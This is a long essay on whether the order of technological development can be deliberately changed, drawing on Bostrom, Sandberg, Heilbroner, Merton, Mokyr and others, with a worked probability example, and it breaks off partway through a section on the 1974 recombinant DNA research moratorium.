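# Can the order of technological development be deliberately changed? The historical evidence

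## What it means to change the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development is a strategy for making new technology less dangerous by developing inventions that reduce a risk before those that create it. For example, a vaccine would exist before a pathogen spreads, or a safe substitute would be on sale before a harmful product becomes widespread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002), and people who worry about engineered pathogens and advanced AI have since adopted it. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the practice to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

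History provides the only direct evidence on whether a government, a funder or a group of scientists can choose which of two inventions comes first. That evidence is easy to misread because people talk about stopping, slowing and steering a technology as if they were the same thing.

### Whether, how fast, in what order, in which design

A capability is something people can do with a technology, whichever design provides it. Programmable computing is one example. It needs switches, which can be relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. As Sandberg points out, a computer does not in principle depend on which of these its builder picks.

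The order in which technologies arrive means which of two or more capabilities becomes usable first. It is distinct from whether people will ever have a capability, how soon they will have it, and which design it will use. An actor can change one of these four things without changing the others. For example, replacing one design with another may leave the capability's arrival date unchanged but still change its risks for decades.

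Changing the order in which technologies arrive is most often confused with changing how fast they arrive. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group accepts that nobody can prevent superintelligence and wants the extra years so that the world is ready. This is a proposal about pace until someone specifies what has to be ready before superintelligence arrives, which would make it a proposal about order.

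When all technologies speed up or slow down together, the pace of development changes but the order does not. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 happen within ten years. The atomic bomb would still come after penicillin, but the 17 years between the discovery of penicillin and the first bomb test would shrink to less than two. In an essay quoted in the forum primer *Differential technological development*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that if the world of 1900 had replaced the world of 1800, the nineteenth century would have been a good deal more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. He concludes that general progress matters much less to the distant future than differential progress does.

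Slowing a technology can change the order of development by letting remedies for its harms arrive before it is widely used. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a paper in economic theory, models a technology that may be harmful but can become harmless as people develop remedies. The rate at which this happens falls, or at best stays level, as the technology spreads, because large-scale harms are harder to mitigate. Slow growth therefore gives regulators time to learn about the risk, and gives safety research, vaccines or new laws time to catch up. This assumes that the remedies do not slow down along with the technology.

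A technology also arrives in stages. People first know how it could work, then somebody builds a working prototype, and then many people use it. Decades can pass between stages. Charles Babbage was designing calculating engines in the 1820s, but nobody completed one to his own plans until 1991, although Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. An actor may hold back one stage without affecting another. For example, secrecy restricts knowledge of how a technology works, while a sales ban restricts its use.

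Which technology comes first depends on the stage of development being compared, such as prototype or wide use. One of Sandberg's clearest cases of protection arriving before a threat is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the encryption now in use. Because a spy can store intercepted messages today and decrypt them once such a computer exists, the new encryption has to be in wide use, not just a prototype, years before anybody owns a large quantum computer.

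### Where the proposal came from

Bostrom argued in 2002 that states probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology that promises large profits, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and when the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal if the ban covers self-replicating machines able to destroy the biosphere. He therefore turned to what "we" can affect, which is the rate at which technologies develop and potentially their sequence. How much we can affect these, he said, depends on who "we" are.

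His examples mostly put defence first. In nanotechnology, the building of machines to atomic precision, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack, because a secret that many people share is extremely hard to contain. In biotechnology he wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible. He applied the same reasoning to superintelligence and concluded that it should come before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence would shorten the gap between dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences against them, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. He thought people would have to face those dangers eventually, whatever they did, so his argument was about which technology should come first.

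Two decades later, the physicist Michael Nielsen examined the passage line by line in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as risk-reducing, and he notes that the argument fails if a superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders. He also thinks that Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. A technology's commercial potential can also change. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, seem to have made some types of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that nobody did.

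The pessimism about bans rests on the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom set out in full in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Under the conjecture, funding one field instead of another changes when people obtain capabilities, but not which ones they eventually obtain. Researchers may reach the neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability may be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people may never develop a technology that they could have developed.

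Sandberg supports the conjecture with an argument called the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose a technology would do more harm than good, and many well-meaning actors each decide separately whether to develop it. If each has, say, a 5 percent chance of going ahead by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n actors, which is about 40 percent for ten actors and 92 percent for fifty. Having many actors also makes protective inventions more likely, since one willing funder is enough to start work on a vaccine.

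No historical record could refute Bostrom's conjecture outright. It gives no date, so a capability that nobody has yet is not a counterexample, and the words "important" and "basic" are open to interpretation. The conjecture is also weaker than technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a course set by its own logic, which people can do little to alter. It leaves open the order in which technologies arrive, which a determinist may consider fixed.

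### Why order matters if everything arrives anyway

Even if the conjecture is true, a dangerous capability could arrive before the protection against it, and the harm done in the meantime may be permanent. A large enough catastrophe would also end scientific and technological effort, and the conjecture holds only while that effort continues. Bostrom says that the consequences of completion may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, as well as on laws, culture, individual choices and chance.

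Technologies that arrive early also affect those that come later. Sandberg mentions that whatever exists first gets a head start in investment, sets the standard that later rivals must meet, influences public attitudes, and prompts the first regulations, which may outlast the technology itself.

He offers two imaginary histories. In the first, people develop vaccines or antibiotics before they begin long sea voyages, and the New World escapes its massive pandemics. He sees no strong reason why the order had to be the one that occurred, and notes that Chinese records of smallpox inoculation go back to 1549 and that the practice may be several centuries older. In the second, rockets precede nuclear weapons, so some people might already live off the planet when nuclear war becomes possible. The first is more persuasive because inoculation needs little equipment, though smallpox inoculation would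 have done nothing against measles or influenza. Both histories concern orders that were possible, but in neither does he identify anyone who could have brought about the better order, which is much harder to show.

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), in passages that the primer *Differential technological development* reproduces. He imagines a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a risky field. Scientists object that cuts are futile because, if the technology is feasible, somebody will develop it anyway. Bostrom replies that it also matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funding can affect all of these. He adds that researchers almost never use the futility argument against an increase in their own funding, though it should apply there too.

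He gives two explanations for the double standard. One is self-serving bias. The other, less comfortable one involves a technology that brings a small benefit to the country that sponsors it and a larger harm to everybody. Each country can reason that the harm will happen whatever it does, so it may as well take the benefit, but every country that reasons this way helps bring the harm about.

Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues brought the idea into the academic literature on innovation policy with *Differential technology development* (2022). They shifted the emphasis from whether technologies are dangerous or beneficial to how they interact. In their account, an actor looks at a whole portfolio of technologies, picks a specific risk, and asks which relative timings would reduce it. An October 2022 abstract of the working paper calls this a "principle" and refers to delaying risky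 technologies. The later revision calls it an "approach", one lens among others, and refers to delaying or halting them. The name also changed in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

Other writers have built on this idea or proposed similar ones. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a forum essay, discusses it alongside "def/acc", the programme for accelerating defensive technology proposed by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for speeding up AI for science and security, is similar in spirit. Its foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, states flatly that technological trajectories are not fate.

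### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues, in a note introducing their preprint, sort risk-reducing technologies by how each acts on the technology that causes the risk.

A safety technology modifies the risky technology. Sandberg's example is permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Many officers resented the locks, and the armed forces were slow to implement them. The codes may even have been all zeros. The locks existed long before anybody could rely on them, which is another reason to ask which stage of arrival a claim is about.

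A defensive technology reduces the harm from another technology without altering it. A vaccine, for example, protects people against an engineered virus but does not change the virus. The boundary is not sharp. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive, though they are part of the car, just as the lock is part of the bomb. Defence is also harder against several dangers at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on it against the misuse of advanced AI, because defences would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction.

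A substitute technology delivers the same benefit with less risk. Solar panels, for example, produce electricity without the emissions of a coal plant. Sandbrink and colleagues use low-emission energy as their model case, but it is an awkward one, because coal had been in wide use for well over a century before solar power became cheap. Policy could still change how far fossil fuels spread before the substitute was ready to displace them. Sandbrink and colleagues write in their 2022 abstract that the approach may still be useful late in the diffusion of a harmful technology. That extension is reasonable, but it makes success easier to claim, and late replacement should not be counted as a case in which the safer technology arrived first.

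Using these categories requires knowing which technologies reduce risk. Nielsen doubts that this can generally be known in advance. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looks defensive, yet many analysts argued that a country with a shield would have less to fear from retaliation and so be more likely to strike first. Vaccines can also help an attacker, since an army that has vaccinated its own soldiers can release the disease. Some people see geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a remedy for global warming, while Bostrom has warned against forms of it that would let single individuals change the climate drastically. Nielsen finds it clear enough that flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft reduce risk, but he finds the long-run effects of new fields much harder to classify and wants them evaluated repeatedly and independently. Historians can judge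 more easily in hindsight, but they may then be tempted to credit people with a purpose that they could not have had at the time.

### A worked example

Let A be a dangerous capability and B the protection against it. Forecasters expect A in 10 years and B in 12. The errors in these two forecasts are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 3 years.

The order depends on the gap between the two dates, B's minus A's. The gap has a mean of 2 years. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, 9 + 9 = 18, so its standard deviation is √18, or about 4.24 years. B, the protection, comes first when the gap is negative. Without any intervention, the probability of that is Φ(−2/4.24) ≈ 0.32, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

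If the actor delays A by 3 years, the mean gap becomes −1 year, and the probability that B comes first rises to Φ(1/4.24) ≈ 0.59. Bringing B forward by 3 years has the same effect on the order. But if A and B both depend on an earlier invention and the actor delays that invention instead, both dates move by 3 years and the probability stays at 0.32.

| Intervention | Expected date of A | Expected date of B | Probability that B comes first | Average unprotected time |
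|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 10 | year 12 | 0.32 | 2.9 years |
| Delay A by 3 years | year 13 | year 12 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Advance B by 3 years | year 10 | year 9 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Delay a shared prerequisite by 3 years | year 13 | year 15 | 0.32 | 2.9 years |

The last column gives the average time during which A exists without B, counting zero whenever B comes first. Delaying A by 3 years cuts this average by more than half. Part of the reduction comes from cases in which A still arrives first but B follows it sooner. An intervention can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't reverse the order.

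Even a delay longer than the expected gap does not guarantee that B arrives first. After the 3-year delay, B still arrives second about 41 percent of the time, and the actor would have to hold A back for almost seven and a half years to give B a 90 percent chance of arriving first. Delays are much more effective when forecasts are better. With errors of 1 year instead of 3, the same 3-year delay raises B's chance from 8 to 76 percent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a breakthrough in a parent science tends to bring both dates forward. This correlation narrows the spread of the gap and makes a delay to A alone more effective. With 3-year errors and a correlation of 0.5, the 3-year delay raises B's chance from 25 to 63 percent.

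### Four tests for a historical case

In the example, if somebody delays A by 3 years and B arrives first, B would have come first anyway in more than half of cases (0.32 out of 0.59). A historian might well credit the delay in those cases too. Four tests guard against that mistake, and against confusing order with pace or design.

1. *Which two capabilities does the case compare, and at which stage?* The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, fails here. Sandberg thinks that it probably brought the bomb forward by a decade or more. That is a change of pace. The order its sponsors cared about was between countries, the United States ahead of Germany, and no protective capability came in ahead of the weapon.

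2. *Did the actor intend the change?* Petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary, but the refiners were selling lamp fuel, not protecting whales. Accidents of this kind show that an order can vary. They don't show that anybody can choose it.

3. *How did the arrival differ from the counterfactual, that is, from what would have happened had the actor not intervened?* Nobody observes the counterfactual, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence, such as the progress of rival programmes, plans that predate the intervention, or countries where nobody intervened.

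4. *How long did the difference last?* If the completion conjecture is even roughly right, most delays end. A year in which nobody prepares is worth little, and a delay to A changes the order only if B arrives before the delay runs out.

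## Does technology follow a fixed order? The evidence from invention

If technological determinism is right about order, nobody can move a protective invention ahead of a dangerous one, and money or regulation can at most change the pace. But writers use the term for several claims. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner separated two of them. The first is that technology has to evolve in the sequence it does. The second is that a given technology produces a particular kind of society, as Karl Marx suggested when he wrote that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. Only the first claim bears on whether people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Even if steam power transformed every society that adopted it, it could still have been possible a century earlier.

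The collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) reprints Heilbroner's article alongside an essay by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, who distinguishes three meanings of determinism. Some writers mean that the past and the laws of nature allow only one technological future. Others mean that a society has come to value efficiency so highly that it adopts whatever is most efficient, though its values could change. Still others mean only that technologies have unintended effects, which make them harder to steer but do not fix the order in which they develop.

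### The case for a single path

Heilbroner believed that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view a society has to master the hand-mill before the steam-mill, the steam-mill before the hydroelectric plant, and electricity before nuclear power.

He gave two reasons. People cannot build a machine that depends on facts nobody knows, and they need the skill to make its parts. Hero of Alexandria built a steam device in antiquity, but it was a toy. A useful engine needed large iron cylinders that were cast fairly accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century. Other industries must also be able to supply and use the new machine, which takes specialised trades and a large stock of capital.

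Heilbroner offered three pieces of indirect evidence that technology follows a single path: independent inventors often arrive at the same thing, technology rarely leaps (nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700), and scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead. The lack of leaps is weak evidence, because inventors start from what already exists whichever path they take. The forecasts are not much stronger, because someone may correctly predict that two capabilities will both exist in 50 years without knowing which will come first.

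Heilbroner did not claim to have proved his case, and said he knew of no empirical studies on the question. He also accepted much of the opposing argument. Manufacturers in France and then England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner concluded that society influences where people apply technology, but that the general level of technology may still follow its own sequence.

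Some later evidence supports him on prerequisites. The Technium's *Why Leapfrogging is Rare*, an essay by Kevin Kelly, reports World Bank figures from the 2000s on technologies that had reached 5 percent of a national market. In rich countries, 23 of 28 went on to reach more than half the market. In developing countries, only 6 of 67 did. Kelly argues that this is because new technology depends on older technology, as computers depend on a reliable electricity supply. Low incomes and tight government budgets could also produce this pattern. Kelly allows that gadgets may not have to pass through earlier stages, even if infrastructure does. A country needs electricity before it can have digital music, but it does not need vinyl records.

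### Lists of duplicate inventions

The best-known evidence for inevitability is simultaneous invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and four observers reported sunspots in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas thought that inventors mostly combine things that already exist, so once the components are available, somebody will put them together. They asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010).

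The sociologist Robert Merton collected some 260 cases of duplicate discovery of his own. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he complained that scholars had been noticing duplicates and drawing the same conclusion from them for at least a century and a half without taking the idea further. He wanted to use duplicates to study how science works, for instance by comparing how often they occur in different sciences. He also stated the hypothesis more carefully than most. He wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The condition about attention leaves room for deliberate change, since funders and governments can direct attention.

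Merton argued elsewhere that even a discovery made only once is usually a potential duplicate, because other researchers drop their own work when they see the result in print. This certainly happens, but a list of discoveries cannot test the hypothesis if duplicates count as support and single discoveries do not count against it.

Lists can also overcount, because a short label can make two people's work look more similar than it was. Ogburn and Thomas credited both Immanuel Kant (1755) and Pierre-Simon Laplace (1796) with the hypothesis that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, though they acknowledged that Laplace's account was more detailed. Broader labels produce more duplicates. Claimants may also have heard of each other's work, and Ogburn and Thomas noted disputes over several of their entries, including the telescope and the steamboat. The 41-year gap between Kant and Laplace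 is a separate problem, because it shows that the idea had no fixed date.

Even perfect duplicates do not show that a discovery had to happen when it did. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?* (2002), suggests that they may show little more than that several inventors had access to the same knowledge. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed how far chance alone could explain them. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Several men would sometimes reach for the same apple, leaving other apples untouched.

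Price's model can be used to estimate how many discoveries people miss. Suppose the number of people who independently find each idea in some period follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The chance that nobody finds a given idea is e^(−μ). Among the ideas that are found, the share with two or more finders is 1 − μe^(−μ)/(1 − e^(−μ)). With μ = 1, as in the orchard, 42 percent of the ideas found have more than one finder, enough to make a long list, even though 37 percent of all the ideas remain unfound.

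### How common duplicates are

A list of independent discoveries cannot show what share of all discoveries they make up, because its compilers do not count the discoveries that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed several studies that allow such an estimate in *How common is independent discovery?*. Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966. Hill and Stein used a databank to which structural biologists submit their models of proteins before publication. Painter and colleagues searched papers in evolutionary medicine for new technical terms. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds studied "interference" decisions, in which the US patent office ruled on who had invented something first.

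| Study | What counted as a duplicate | Share | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Somebody had already anticipated the respondent's current project | 1.2% so far, or about 2.5% over a whole project | Scientists judged for themselves what counted as the same result |
| Hill and Stein | Separate teams worked on closely related proteins at the same time | 2.9% | Proteins are visible targets, which makes duplication likelier |
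| Painter and colleagues | More than one paper introduced a lasting new term in the same year | 5.6% | Includes several papers by the same author |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | The patent office issued an interference decision | 0.02% | Misses duplicates that never led to a decision |

Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of occurring to somebody else, the chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. This assumes that the annual chance is constant and the same for every idea, but it is almost certainly higher for important ideas. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and papers on duplicated proteins received 26 citations in five years, while papers on other proteins received 17. If an important idea has a 10 percent annual chance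 of occurring to somebody else, the chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years falls to 12 percent.

Clancy concludes that the broad course of scientific and technical knowledge is robust, but its details could have turned out differently. This fits Bostrom's completion conjecture, which covers only important basic capabilities. The exceptions are ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people look for them, so a single researcher who gives up may delay one for a long time. Someone who wants a protective technology to arrive sooner will therefore probably achieve more by funding a neglected problem than by funding one that many people are already working on.

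Wars and political divisions provide another test, because they separate researchers who would otherwise read each other's work. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, found that the share of scientists' citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent after the First World War began. The titles of papers from the two sides also grew less alike each year until the war ended. Some of this divergence may have arisen because governments wanted different things from their scientists, rather than from the separation. During the Cold War, which lasted longer, Borjas and Doran describe whole areas of mathematics that flourished in the Soviet Union while Americans did little work in them. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work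 on such problems. Two advanced scientific communities can therefore go in different directions for decades, although neither example concerns the order in which usable technologies arrived.

### What social shaping explains

Many historians and sociologists reject the idea that technology follows its own course. They hold that social choices, interests and institutions affect which technologies people develop and in what form. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the bicycle the standard example.

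In the 1870s the leading bicycle design was the high-wheeler, with pedals fixed to an enormous front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and daring, while many women and older people thought it was dangerous because it threw riders over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker argued that these groups were in effect looking at different machines, each with different faults to correct. Designers who cared about safety tried lower wheels and a chain drive. The air-filled tyre was first meant to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not consider vibration a problem, and they laughed at the tyre until riders using it started winning races. The modern design became dominant only in the 1890s, after several designs had competed for about two decades.

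The bicycle's history is good evidence that "better" had no single meaning in design until people agreed on what a bicycle was for. It provides little evidence about the order of inventions, such as whether people could have had cars before bicycles, because every group was choosing among ways of providing much the same capability.

*Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile guidance. MacKenzie found that making missiles more accurate took sustained money and political support, and did not follow naturally from engineering progress as many people had assumed. The US Air Force wanted enough accuracy to destroy protected military targets such as missile silos, while the Navy at first wanted its submarine missiles to threaten cities, which required much less precision. These are separate capabilities, so the case concerns which capabilities people pursued and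 when. But both superpowers eventually built very accurate missiles, and there is no comparable rivalry in which neither side tried to build them.

The historian Thomas Hughes tried to reconcile the two camps with his idea of technological momentum. He argued that people can shape a technological system fairly easily while it is young. As it grows, it acquires factories, trained staff and organisations whose future depends on it, and it begins to shape society more than society shapes it. One of his examples is the German chemical firm BASF, which learned to make ammonia under high pressure and supplied it for explosives in the First World War. After the war, the firm used its engineers and equipment for high-pressure chemistry to make methanol and then to develop petrol from coal.

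BASF's history shows how one technology can make another arrive sooner. After developing ammonia synthesis, the people who had worked on it looked for another use for their skills. Increasing returns, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, can add to this momentum. Hughes did not consider momentum irreversible, but his account implies that intervening early is easier. The account does not predict which of two young technologies will succeed, and later observers may see momentum in a system simply because it survived.

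### Prerequisites fix only part of the order

Strict prerequisites can still allow technologies to develop in many different orders. Suppose two technologies each require five steps in a fixed order, and neither depends on the other. Inventors can complete the ten steps in 252 different orders without violating any prerequisite, and each technology is finished first in half of them. Heilbroner's examples come almost entirely from a single chain of prerequisites, the production of power, where his case is strongest.

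Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted designs for a telephone to the patent office at almost the same time in 1876, so the telephone would probably have arrived at about that time without Bell. That does not show that the telephone had to come before the phonograph, which Thomas Edison invented a year later. His machine used a hand crank, a stylus and a sheet of tinfoil, but no electricity. Although Edison got the idea while working on telegraphs and telephones, a mechanic could have built a phonograph without either.

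Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are replaceable. Showing that technology A had to come before technology B would require several independent societies that all reached A first. Kelly's The Technium offers evidence of this kind, citing ancient technologies that he says developed in roughly the same order on different continents when communication between them was slow or absent. But there are exceptions. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on clay figurines, yet archaeologists have found no carts there. A determinist can plausibly reply that they had no animals to pull a cart, but that means the order depended on local conditions. Even a similar order among ancient tools would not establish that modern inventions have a fixed order.

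### Inventions that came late

If people had everything they needed for an invention long before they made it, its timing was flexible. The sociologist Ernest Burgess wrote in *The Function of Socialization in Social Evolution* (1916) that two possible inventions may have similar technical preconditions, yet people perfect one and never conceive of the other because social stimuli and demand differ.

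The optical telegraph is an example of an invention that could have come earlier. In the 1790s Claude Chappe's system began sending messages across France through a chain of towers with movable arms, which operators read by telescope. Mokyr reports that under optimal conditions a signal could travel from Paris to Toulon in 12 minutes, compared with two days for a messenger on horseback. The network eventually had 530 stations. The system needed no electricity, and telescopes had been available since 1608. Robert Hooke described a similar scheme to the Royal Society in London in 1684, over a century before anybody built a national network. The delay ended when a revolutionary government at war needed fast communication and was willing to pay for it.

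The flying shuttle, which John Kay patented in 1733, may have been possible for even longer before it appeared. It let a weaver send the thread across a loom by pulling a cord. Kay made it mostly from wood, and the design seems to have needed no new scientific discovery. But a missing prerequisite is easy to overlook after three centuries. An invention that looks simple may have needed cheaper materials or a larger market, and some apparently late inventions had obscure predecessors that failed.

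Scientific understanding is also a weaker constraint than Heilbroner suggested. Mokyr points out that people used aspirin for many decades before researchers discovered how it works. In the early twentieth century, Alfred Wilm found by accident that a heated and quenched aluminium alloy hardens over the following days. Metallurgists took years to explain why, but the alloy was usable before then. Protective technologies can also precede a full theory of the danger. Edward Jenner vaccinated against smallpox in 1796, long before anyone established that germs cause disease.

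Not every technology has this much slack. Mokyr thinks the main limit on past societies was knowledge they could have had but did not. Nuclear weapons, for example, followed the discovery of fission by less than seven years. An actor has the best chance of changing the order when a protective technology has been feasible for a while and the dangerous one still lacks a prerequisite.

### Does competition choose for us?

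In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that could make technology follow a predictable course even though people make real choices at every step. He called it military-economic adaptationism. Societies whose technologies make them richer or stronger can conquer others, outcompete them or frighten them into imitation. Over time, the surviving societies come to share those technologies, even if most of their people would have preferred a world without them.

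On Dafoe's argument, Pinch and Bijker could be right about bicycles and Heilbroner about industrialisation. Interests and culture matter a great deal over a few years within one industry, but competition removes many of the differences over a century of rivalry between states. Mokyr's account of Tokugawa Japan may be an example. Its rulers restricted firearms and isolated the country, and for a long time they could do so safely. But once European economies began to industrialise, Mokyr argues, no other society was safe, however stable it had been.

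The argument is weaker when applied to the order of development. Competition can spread a technology only after somebody has developed it, and selection between societies may take generations. A government that wants a vaccine developed five years before a pathogen needs much less freedom than one that wants to abolish an advantageous weapon forever. Competition also helps protective technologies spread when they confer an advantage.

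Constructivists, who emphasise the social shaping of technology, can also object that people must decide what counts as an advantage. The missile designers MacKenzie studied never learned how accurate their weapons would be in a nuclear war, so the Air Force and the Navy competed on estimates and doctrines. Dotson (2015) examines the social processes that lead citizens to regard some technologies as unavoidable. If enough people believe that a rival will build something, they may build it themselves and confirm the prediction. This is a serious objection to treating every arms race as inevitable, but it does not refute Dafoe, because a belief can have social causes and still be correct. A state that wrongly dismisses a rival's weapon may also be defeated before it can correct the mistake.

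### Testing claims about what would have happened

Both sides of this dispute rely on claims about what would have happened if history had gone differently. Determinists say that someone else would have made the same invention, and their critics say that another technology could have come first. In *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology* (2014), the historian Eric Schatzberg argues that historians cannot avoid such claims, because saying that one event caused another implies that the second would not have happened without the first. He objects only to elaborate stories about alternative worlds, which he regards as historical fiction.

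Schatzberg's remedy is to look for alternatives that people at the time took seriously and left evidence of, such as rejected plans, prototypes and products. His example is the wooden aeroplane. Metal became standard for high-performance military aircraft in the mid-1930s, apparently because it was technically superior. But a few designers kept working with wood, using new synthetic glues, and moulded plywood prototypes began to appear by 1937. When aluminium ran short at the start of the Second World War, several countries built wooden aircraft, including the very successful British Mosquito. These aircraft support Schatzberg's limited conclusion that manufacturers could have used wood much more widely, at least until the end of the war.

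Jack Brown applied a similar method to the Eads Bridge in St. Louis, whose steel design had been widely celebrated as an engineering triumph. He found that a rival proposal that lost the competition was workable and almost certainly cheaper, though perhaps less durable. Both examples concern design rather than order. The best equivalent evidence about order would be a working prototype of the later technology, or a credible plan for it, that predates the earlier technology. Hooke's 1684 proposal for an optical telegraph is evidence of this kind. The method probably misses some real possibilities, since an alternative that nobody tried leaves no prototype.

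Mokyr instead removes one piece of knowledge from history and asks what else would have had to change. In 1819 Hans Oersted noticed that an electric current moves a compass needle, which led to the electromagnetic telegraph. Without that discovery, Mokyr thinks, inventors might have made telegraphs that used the chemical effects of electricity, which some were still attempting in the 1840s. Without the battery, no electric telegraph would have worked, and Chappe's towers might have become the normal way to send messages over long distances. He calls his general position "constrained contingency", meaning that many technologies are physically impossible and historical events determine which of the possible ones are developed.

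This method is useful because other historians can dispute the specific dependency claimed at each step. In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin recommended further safeguards, including changing as little of the real past as possible and checking that the imagined change is compatible with everything left unchanged. For example, a historian who imagines a seventeenth-century government building a telegraph network would need to explain why it would have paid for one.

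Short counterfactuals are also more reliable than long ones. If a claim depends on two uncertain steps, each with an 80 percent chance of being right if the earlier steps are right, the whole claim has a 64 percent chance of being right. With five such steps, the chance falls to 33 percent. The claim that a funding decision brought a device forward by five years may depend on only a couple of steps, such as the state of rival projects and how quickly they could have found money elsewhere, while the claim that the same decision changed the following century depends on many more.

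## Pausing research: recombinant DNA and later moratoria by scientists

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that several laboratories were already planning. Scientists still cite this moratorium, a temporary halt while people work out an activity's risks or rules, as a model. It is directly relevant to the order of technological development because the biologists wanted particular safeguards in place before particular experiments went ahead. Letters, guidelines and a long patent lawsuit make it possible to date the safeguards and the experiments.

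Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s researchers learned to attach a foreign gene to a carrier molecule, called a vector, and put it into bacteria, which copied the gene whenever they divided. This technique, called gene cloning, gave biologists a way to study single genes and raised the possibility of using bacteria to make medicines such as insulin. But the usual host was *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and spread.

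### From one cancelled experiment to a general pause

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was the first to hold back. In 1970 he proposed that his student Janet Mertz put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, one of her instructors telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. Berg then dropped the experiment, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 study for a US bioethics commission.

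Berg's restraint did not hold back the technique. By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had moved genes between bacteria and had worked with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, to put frog DNA into *E. coli*. Yi (2025) argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Morrow's experiment alarmed biologists and attracted commercial interest because it showed that bacteria could carry animal genes.

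Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the committee's request in *Science* on 26 July 1974 as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, usually called the Berg letter. The committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to molecules that copy themselves in bacteria. The committee asked only that researchers "carefully weigh" plans to clone other animal DNA. Its request was much narrower than the moratorium on all recombinant experiments that a judge described in the later patent case.

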